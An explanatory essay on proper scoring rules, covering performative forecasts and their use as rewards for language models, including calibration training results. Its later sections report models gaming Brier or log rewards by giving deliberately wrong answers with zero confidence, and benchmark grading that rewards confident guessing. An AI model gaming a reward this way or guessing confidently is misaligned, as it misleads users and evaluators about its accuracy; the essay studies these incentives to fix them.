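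Over 100 matches, the honest forecaster would win more than 99.9% of the time, so they would have little to gain from hedging. But the prize would still give them no reason to prefer 0.8 to 0.65. Forecasters who are behind have the opposite incentive, because extreme forecasts give them a better chance of catching up. Monroe and colleagues prove that two closely matched forecasters will be nearly honest if they are uncertain enough about each other's entries. They expect this to fail with several strong contestants, because each has to beat the best of the others.

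### Forecasts that change the outcome

Suppose a newspaper publishes a probability q that a bank will suffer a run, and a higher q leads more people to withdraw their money. After publication, the probability of a run is 0.2 + 0.6q. The only forecast that matches the resulting probability is 0.5, which has an expected Brier score of 0.25. If the forecaster says 0 instead, the probability of a run is 0.2 and the expected score is 0.20, which is better. For any report, the expected score is

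0.2 + 0.2q(1 − q)

The expected Brier score is highest at q = 0.5, so the only honest report is also the worst one. Normally the forecaster can't change the part of the score that comes from the event's own uncertainty, but here a report of 0 lowers it from 0.25 to 0.16, which outweighs the added squared error of 0.04. The log score reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. The best reports are then about 0.17 and 0.83, and a report of 0.17 leads to a real probability of about 0.30.

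John McCarthy explicitly assumed in his 1956 paper that neither the forecaster nor the client could influence the event. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023), Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues examined what happens without that assumption. They proved that every strictly proper score fails to make honest reporting optimal in some situations, even when there is exactly one self-fulfilling forecast. If the effect of the forecast on the outcome is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth functions, the best report is almost never honest unless it gives some outcome a probability of 0 or 1. In 948 simulated cases with five outcomes and the Brier score, the straight-line distance between the reported and actual probabilities averaged 0.10.

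With two outcomes, we can design a loss that makes the error as small as we like if we know a limit on the forecast's influence. For the bank, putting the concave curve H(q) = −e^(12q) into the tangent formula gives a strictly proper loss under which the best report is 0.625. The probability of a run is then 0.575, so the error is 0.05. But this loss is about 160,000 times as sensitive to small errors near 1 as near 0, and Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every loss that keeps the error small has a similar imbalance. With three or more outcomes, no proper loss can make the error arbitrarily small for every influence within a given limit. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, also found that proper scores can reward manipulation, and constructed a simple class of rules that avoids rewarding it in a particular model of yes-or-no forecasts.

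The problem arises only if the forecaster takes their own influence into account. Suppose they instead match their forecast to how often runs happened in similar cases. If they start by saying 0, runs happen 20% of the time, so they raise their forecast to 0.2. Runs then happen 32% of the time, so they say 0.32, and so on. The forecasts approach 0.5, the honest answer. Oesterheld and colleagues show that several procedures of this kind lead to self-fulfilling forecasts under suitable conditions.

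### Forecasting the result of each action

Properization can't repair the bank forecast unless the evaluator knows how the public will react. But an evaluator who knew the formula 0.2 + 0.6q could calculate the answer, 0.5, without asking a forecaster.

It helps to ask for a separate forecast for each action that people might take in response. If the forecast affects the outcome only by changing the action, the probability of the outcome given each action doesn't depend on the forecast. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) shows that a correct forecast then always exists. But ordinary proper scores can still reward lying, as Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm showed in 2010. Suppose patients recover with probability 0.5 under treatment A and 0.25 under treatment B, and a hospital uses whichever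 treatment has the higher forecast. If the forecaster is honest, the hospital uses A, and the expected Brier score is 0.25. If the forecaster says 0.2 for A, the hospital uses B, so the false forecast is never tested and the expected score improves to 0.19.

The Bayes act does help in this case. The hospital can score the forecaster by the hospital's own loss, say 1 unit whenever a patient doesn't recover. Honest forecasts then have an expected loss of 0.5, compared with 0.75 for the lie. Boeken and colleagues credit this result to Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer. It assumes that the hospital chooses the best treatment according to the forecasts, and that the forecasts affect patients only through that choice.

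This loss is proper but not strictly proper, since forecasts of 0.9 for A and 0.1 for B lead to the same treatment as honest ones. If the hospital knows the two treatments differ by at least some amount, it can add a strictly proper score for the treatment it uses, scaled down so it never outweighs that difference. The forecaster then also has a reason to state the right probability for that treatment, but not for the other one.

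When outcomes are hard to value, the hospital may not be able to write down its own loss. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) proposes using two or more competing forecasters instead. Each receives their own score minus the average score of the others, much as in the lottery contest. A forecaster then gains nothing by steering the hospital towards a more predictable treatment, because that makes the task easier for everyone. The hospital judges each treatment by its most favourable forecast. If one forecaster says 0.2 for A and the other honestly says 0.5, the hospital uses A, and the liar has an expected Brier score of 0.34 against the honest forecaster's 0.25.

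Hudson proves that in equilibrium, when no forecaster can gain by changing their report alone, the hospital chooses the treatment it would prefer if it knew the true probabilities. The proof assumes that every forecaster knows them. This is a strong assumption, since people often consult several experts because each knows something different. In a small simulation with eight actions, models trained to compete in this way became more accurate about all the actions. Models that could gain by steering the decision improved early on, then became less accurate about the actions overall. The simulation deliberately built in that incentive, so it doesn't show how often the problem would arise in ordinary training.

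### Forecasts that nobody scores

Another way to test the forecast for A is for the hospital to use the treatment with the higher forecast 98% of the time and the other treatment 2% of the time, and to divide each Brier score by the probability of using that treatment. The expected total is then the sum of the ordinary expected scores for A and B, whichever one the hospital prefers, so honesty about both is optimal. Boeken and colleagues attribute this method to Yiling Chen and others. Its drawbacks are that some patients receive the worse treatment and that the hospital multiplies their scores by 50. Hudson also points out that people often can't commit to taking a sufficiently bad action at random.

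Unresolved questions create a similar problem if one answer is more likely to be recorded than the other. Suppose the authority records every flood but only half of the dry days, and scores only the days it records. Floods then count twice as much as dry days, so a forecaster who believes the probability of a flood is 0.3 does best to report 0.46. If a broken gauge instead deletes the records of 10% of days regardless of the weather, honesty is still optimal, because every expected loss shrinks by the same proportion.

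If the authority knows the chance of recording each outcome, it can change a report of 0.3 to 0.46 itself before scoring, or double the loss on the dry days it records. Neither method works if one answer can never be confirmed. For example, investigators asking "Has this company ever hidden a chemical leak?" might find proof of a leak, but they could never prove that there wasn't one. If the evaluator scores the question only after finding proof, anyone who thinks a leak is possible should report 1. The evaluator should instead ask whether proof will emerge by a certain date, and count its absence as a "no". That question always has an answer, but it differs from the original, so someone who gives a leak a probability of 0.4 and thinks half of all leaks come to light in time should now report 0.2.

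Forecasters can also choose which questions to answer. Suppose a site averages each user's Brier score over the questions they answer. A user who gives one event a probability of 0.5 and another a probability of 0.02 expects an average score of about 0.135 if they answer both questions, but about 0.02 if they skip the first. Their answers are honest either way, but the averages no longer show who is the better forecaster. Using the total loss would be worse, because the best strategy would be to answer nothing.

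The site could assign a fixed loss for skipping. If that loss is 0.16, users do best to answer only when their belief is below 0.2 or above 0.8. With properization, the site can make this choice for them by asking for a probability on every question and assigning a loss of 0.16 whenever the forecast is between those limits. Users then have no reason to lie, but forecasts of 0.3 and 0.7 receive the same loss.

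A better default is to give anyone who skips a question the loss of the crowd's forecast. If the crowd's forecast is c and the user believes p, the user expects answering honestly to reduce their Brier loss by (p − c)² compared with skipping. This is never negative, and it is largest on the questions where the user disagrees most with the crowd.

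## Proper scores as rewards and grades for language models

A language model writes text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary and usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. Developers first *pretrain* the model on a huge collection of text by minimising the cross-entropy of the next token. Since the log score is strictly proper, the expected loss is lowest only when each token's probability matches how often it follows the preceding text. This trains the model to predict text, whether or not the text is true.

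### Good token probabilities, false answers

Suppose someone asks a pretrained model for the birthday of an obscure engineer, which the training text never mentions. In similar text, 80% of such questions are answered with a date and 20% with "I don't know". The model's best forecast of the reply, given what it knows, is the one that minimises its expected loss: a probability of 0.2 for "I don't know", with the other 0.8 spread evenly over 365 dates. But if the model samples its replies from this forecast, almost 80% of them will be false, because a date picked at random is wrong 364 times out of 365.

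*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version of this. For arbitrary facts such as birthdays, the error rate of a calibrated pretrained model is at least roughly the fraction of facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If that fraction is 20%, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the training text contains no errors. A finished system can still avoid false answers. For example, a program that looks up answers in a database and otherwise says "I don't know" makes no such errors, though it would predict text very poorly.

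Token probabilities are also an awkward measure of confidence in an answer. An answer's probability is split among the different ways of writing it, such as "3 May" and "May 3rd". Multiple-choice questions avoid this because one letter stands for each answer, and Kalai and colleagues reproduce a chart in which the pretrained version of GPT-4 is well calibrated on such questions. But even on these questions, a model that reasons in writing first has usually chosen its answer before it states it, so the answer's tokens have probabilities near 1 whether or not the reasoning was sound.

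Other strictly proper scores could replace cross-entropy in pretraining. Computing the Brier score of a whole text would require summing the squared probabilities of every possible text, which is infeasible, whereas the log score needs only the probability of the actual text. In 2024 Chenze Shao and colleagues avoided this sum by applying scores such as the Brier score to each token separately. The total is still strictly proper for the text, but like cross-entropy, it is limited to scoring forecasts of wording.

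### Grading with an option to abstain

After pretraining, developers often train a language model further with *reinforcement learning*. The model generates several responses to a question, a program gives each one a reward, and training makes the responses with higher rewards more likely. Rewards are losses with the sign flipped, so in the rest of this section higher is better.

The simplest reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. An answer with probability p of being right has an expected reward of p, while "I don't know" gets 0, so even a guess with a 1% chance of being right has a higher expected reward than "I don't know". The reward is also the same whatever confidence the model states, so, as *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) points out, training with it does not discourage confident errors.

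Kalai and colleagues propose giving 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer, and stating the rule in the question. The expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

This is positive exactly when p is above t. The penalty is 1 point for t = 0.5, 3 points for t = 0.75 (the 2025 paper misprints this as 2) and 9 points for t = 0.9.

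The rule is a threshold loss. A wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points compared with abstaining, and abstaining when the answer would have been right loses 1 point, so the threshold is t. If the model states a confidence and the evaluator counts the answer only when that confidence is above t, the score is proper for the confidence but, like other threshold losses, not strictly proper. Asking the same questions with different values of t gives more information, because the value at which a model stops answering indicates how confident it is.

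### The argument about benchmarks

Kalai and colleagues argue that false answers persist because of ordinary grading. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine marked every answer right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but its rubric might still score an admission of ignorance below a fair answer containing a falsehood. Developers choose models and methods partly by these scores, so Kalai and colleagues want the main benchmarks to change their grading. They think adding more specialised tests for false answers won't be enough.

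*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026, the version published in *Nature*) gives an example from SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered nearly all of them and got more than three-quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often abstained, but its accuracy was slightly lower than o4-mini's. When the instructions stated the scoring rule, GPT-5-mini had the higher accuracy.

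They also tested a simple safeguard on four leading models. Each model answered twice, compared its two answers, and abstained if they disagreed. This reduced the number of wrong answers for every model, but also the number of right ones, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the safeguard.

These results show what accuracy rewards, but not how many false answers it has caused. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, acknowledges that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) describes another explanation, DeVilling's argument that training on human feedback rewards fluent assertion over well-founded claims. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) accepts the criticism of benchmarks and extends it to *reward models*, programs that predict how people will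 rate a response. Both explanations could be true, but if human raters prefer confident answers, changing how benchmarks are graded will remove only part of the incentive. InfoQ's *OpenAI Study Investigates the Causes of LLM Hallucinations and Potential Solutions* (2025) also reports disagreement about what counts as a hallucination.

The rule is harder to use for training than for grading. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) argues that a fixed penalty teaches a model one attitude to risk, which won't suit every user. Wu and colleagues had earlier tried putting the value of t in the prompt, but the model didn't learn to behave differently for different values.

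### From many thresholds to one stated confidence

Another option is to ask for a confidence q and average the rule over all thresholds. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, develop this idea. If threshold t has weight w(t), and the answer counts whenever q is above t, the rewards are

right answer: ∫ w(t) dt, with t running from 0 to q

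wrong answer: −∫ w(t) × t/(1 − t) dt, with t running from 0 to q

If every threshold has positive weight, the reward is strictly proper for the stated confidence. It also encourages the model to choose the answer most likely to be right, because a higher p raises the expected reward at every threshold where the answer counts.

Setting w(t) = 2(1 − t) gives a reward of 1 − (1 − q)² for a right answer and −q² for a wrong one, which is the ordinary reward for correctness minus the one-sided Brier score. Putting all the weight at t = 0 gives the ordinary reward alone.

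### Adding a Brier score to the reward

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained models with this combination of correctness and the Brier score. Each response contained some reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong with it, and a confidence between 0 and 1. An honest confidence of p has an expected reward of

p − p(1 − p) = p²

This rises with p, so the model does best to give its most probable answer and state the right confidence in it.

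Damani and colleagues mainly used Qwen2.5-7B, a fairly small open model. They trained one version on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs, and another on 15,000 mathematics problems. In two-thirds of the HotpotQA questions, they had removed one or both of the paragraphs needed. The table compares the original model with versions trained for correctness alone and versions trained for correctness plus the Brier score. The results for "Other tasks" are averages over five or six datasets on different subjects.

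| Training | Accuracy | Brier score | ECE | Accuracy, other tasks | ECE, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA: none | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| HotpotQA: correctness | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| HotpotQA: correctness plus Brier | 62.1% | 0.21 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
| Mathematics: none | 56.1% | 0.40 | 0.39 | 47.8% | 0.45 |
| Mathematics: correctness | 72.9% | 0.28 | 0.26 | 52.5% | 0.49 |
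| Mathematics: correctness plus Brier | 72.7% | 0.17 | 0.10 | 50.9% | 0.25 |

The Brier term greatly improved calibration with almost no loss of accuracy on the tasks used for training. Much of the improvement on HotpotQA came from correcting the general level of confidence. The model trained for correctness alone gave a confidence near 1 almost every time, so its Brier score was about equal to its error rate. The model trained with the Brier term had a Brier score of 0.21, not far below the 0.235 that a model with 62.1% accuracy would get by always giving a confidence of 0.62. Its confidence also tended to be higher for correct answers than for wrong ones, with an AUC-ROC of 0.69, compared with 0.50 for the model trained for correctness alone.

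The reward affected calibration more than the written analysis did. Asking the correctness-only model to analyse its uncertainty reduced its ECE on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the Brier term had an ECE of 0.09 even without the analysis.

Results were similar for OLMo-2-7B, where the ECE was 0.09 with the Brier term and 0.38 without it. The ECE fell less for Qwen3-8B, from 0.36 to 0.23. Damani and colleagues acknowledge that an ECE of around 0.2 on unfamiliar tasks is still large.

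### When the model chooses the question it will be scored on

A language model chooses the answer whose correctness it then forecasts, whereas a weather forecaster can't choose whether it rains. If the reward is only the negative Brier score, a model that honestly reports its probability p of being correct gets an expected reward of −p(1 − p). The model can raise this to zero by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and reporting a confidence of 0.

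Damani and colleagues took a model already trained for correctness and continued training it with the Brier score alone. Accuracy fell to zero and calibration became perfect. When they let the reward change only the analysis and the confidence, not the reasoning or the answer, accuracy stayed at 62.0%, with an ECE of 0.08.

Adding a reward for correctness helps only if it is large enough. Let λ be that reward and L the proper loss on the stated confidence. Damani and colleagues prove that a more probable answer always has at least as high an expected reward exactly when

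L(q, 1) − L(q, 0) ≤ λ for every q

For the Brier score, the left side is 1 − 2q, so λ = 1 is just enough. For the log score, it is ln((1 − q)/q), which grows without limit as q approaches 0, so no finite λ is large enough. With λ = 1 and the log score, an answer with a 50% chance of being right has an expected reward of 0.5 − 0.693 = −0.193, while a deliberate error with a confidence of 0 gets a reward of 0. The deliberate error has the higher expected reward whenever the best available answer has less than about a 65% chance of being right.

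Developers can keep a log score if they limit the stated confidence to a range such as 0.005 to 0.995 and make λ large enough for that range. Shuford and colleagues had suggested a truncated log score in their 1966 paper on examinations. An unlimited penalty is dangerous when it applies to right answers given with low confidence, but it can be safe for confident errors. For example, giving all thresholds equal weight in the averaging formula produces a reward of q for a right answer and q + ln(1 − q) for a wrong one. The penalty for a confident error is unlimited, but a right answer never gets less than a wrong one with the same confidence, so a model gains nothing from deliberate errors.

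Tan and colleagues tested these predictions on Qwen2.5-3B, a smaller model. The table gives its accuracy after training with different rewards on DeepMath, a set of math problems, and on HotpotQA with and without missing paragraphs.

| Reward | DeepMath, easy | HotpotQA with gaps, easy | HotpotQA with gaps, hard | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 53% | 63% | 21% | 66% |
| Brier alone | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
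| Correctness plus Brier | 51% | 63% | 20% | 65% |
| Correctness plus twice Brier | 0% | 53% | 10% | 65% |
| Correctness plus log | 0% | 20% | 2% | 65% |
| Equal weight on all thresholds | 33% | 61% | 19% | 64% |

Doubling the Brier term makes the expected reward for honesty 2p² − p, which is negative when p is below 0.5. As expected, the model gave up mainly on harder questions, with replies such as "Unknown" and a confidence of 0. Tan and colleagues describe accuracy under the safe rewards as largely similar to accuracy under a reward for correctness alone. The reward in the last row is an exception on DeepMath, where accuracy fell from 53% to 33% even though that reward gives no incentive to fail.

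A bad incentive doesn't always have an effect. Damani and colleagues also trained their larger model on HotpotQA with correctness plus the log score, and the model reached 59.5% accuracy and an ECE of 0.07. But on an artificial task, predicting draws from five options with unknown probabilities, accuracy fell to zero with the same reward and reached 34.4% with the Brier version. Most answers in that task were unlikely to be right, so giving up was usually the best policy under the log score reward.

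Even the safe combination gives little reward for attempting hard questions. An attempt with a 10% chance of success, honestly reported, has an expected reward of only 0.01. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) notes that the lowest reward for a right answer equals the highest for a wrong one, and tries giving the Brier term a weight of one-third, which raises the expected reward for the same attempt to 0.07. It also proposes a reward that always keeps a gap between the scores of right and wrong answers.

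### Training and grading forecasts of real events

When a model forecasts a real event, it can't choose an answer that is sure to be wrong, so a proper score alone is a suitable reward. But a common training step can make that reward improper. GRPO compares several responses to the same question by subtracting their average reward from each response's reward and dividing the result by the standard deviation of the rewards.

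Suppose all the model's forecasts for an event are close to 0.8, which is the true probability. Moving from 0.80 to 0.81 raises the Brier reward by about 0.004 if the event happens and lowers it by about 0.016 if it doesn't. Since the event is four times as likely to happen as not, these changes balance on average. Dividing the rewards by their standard deviation makes the two changes the same size, so the model gains on average by raising its forecast. In effect, this replaces the Brier score with absolute error, which rewards forecasts of 0 or 1.

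Michael Bereket and Jure Leskovec reported in 2025 that GRPO makes models overconfident about chance outcomes. Benjamin Turtel and colleagues, who used reinforcement learning to predict real events that year, left out GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the rewards, as did Damani and colleagues.

A model can also learn from a proper score that nobody calculates. Suppose it assigns a probability pₐ to each option a, picks one at random by those probabilities, and receives 1 − pₐ if the choice is right and −pₐ if it is wrong. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) explains why this works with REINFORCE, a basic training method that adjusts the log probability of each choice in proportion to its reward. With yₐ equal to 1 for the right option and 0 for the others, the average adjustment follows the slope

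Σ pₐ(yₐ − pₐ) × (slope of ln pₐ) = Σ (yₐ − pₐ) × (slope of pₐ)

The right-hand side is minus half the slope of the Brier score. The method requires feedback only on whether the chosen option was correct, which helps when nobody learns what would have happened under the other options.

Models without such training have often been overconfident about events. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) tested five models on questions from the prediction market Kalshi. Their average confidence ranged from 74% to 82%, but their accuracy was 65% to 69%. The results for forecasts with confidence above 90% are harder to trust because they are inconsistent. The paper states that models were wrong on 15% to 32% of these forecasts, but elsewhere that DeepSeek-V3.2 was right on only 30.8% of them.

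*ConfidenceBench* (2026) used the Brier score to grade 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions. The most accurate model wasn't the best calibrated, and newer models weren't always better calibrated than older ones. Two models had better Brier scores than the human tester, though one person is a weak baseline.

### Stated confidence and internal belief

A proper reward favours a stated confidence that matches how often the grader accepts the answer, which isn't quite the probability that the answer is true. When training on HotpotQA, Damani and colleagues accepted only answers that matched the official wording exactly, so a model could learn to lower its confidence in true answers with unusual wording. For mathematics, they kept only problems with numerical answers to reduce grading errors.

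These methods also can't reward a confidence that the model never states, as *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out. If a model almost always states 0.9 or 0.95, training will rarely reward it for stating 0.3, even when 0.3 would score better.

A well-calibrated confidence isn't necessarily a report of what the model believes, because an outside observer can predict nearly as well whether the model is right. Damani and colleagues trained a second model to read the first one's reasoning and answers on HotpotQA and predict which answers were right. Its Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.22, compared with 0.21 for the model trained to state its own confidence. On unfamiliar tasks the gap was wider, at 0.27 against 0.21. That might be a sign of self-knowledge, but the difference could also arise because the model trained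 to state its own confidence wrote an analysis of its uncertainty and gave different answers.

*LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026) collected yes-or-no confidence judgements from 20 models on six benchmarks and found no sign that a model's judgements reflect its own particular strengths. A model could still predict its successes fairly well just by recognising which questions are hard for most models.

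The stated confidences aren't fully consistent with one another either. Damani and colleagues asked a trained model the same question many times and added up its average confidence in each different answer. Only one answer could be right, so consistent confidences would add up to at most 1. The total was close to 1 on HotpotQA but often above 1 on unfamiliar tasks.
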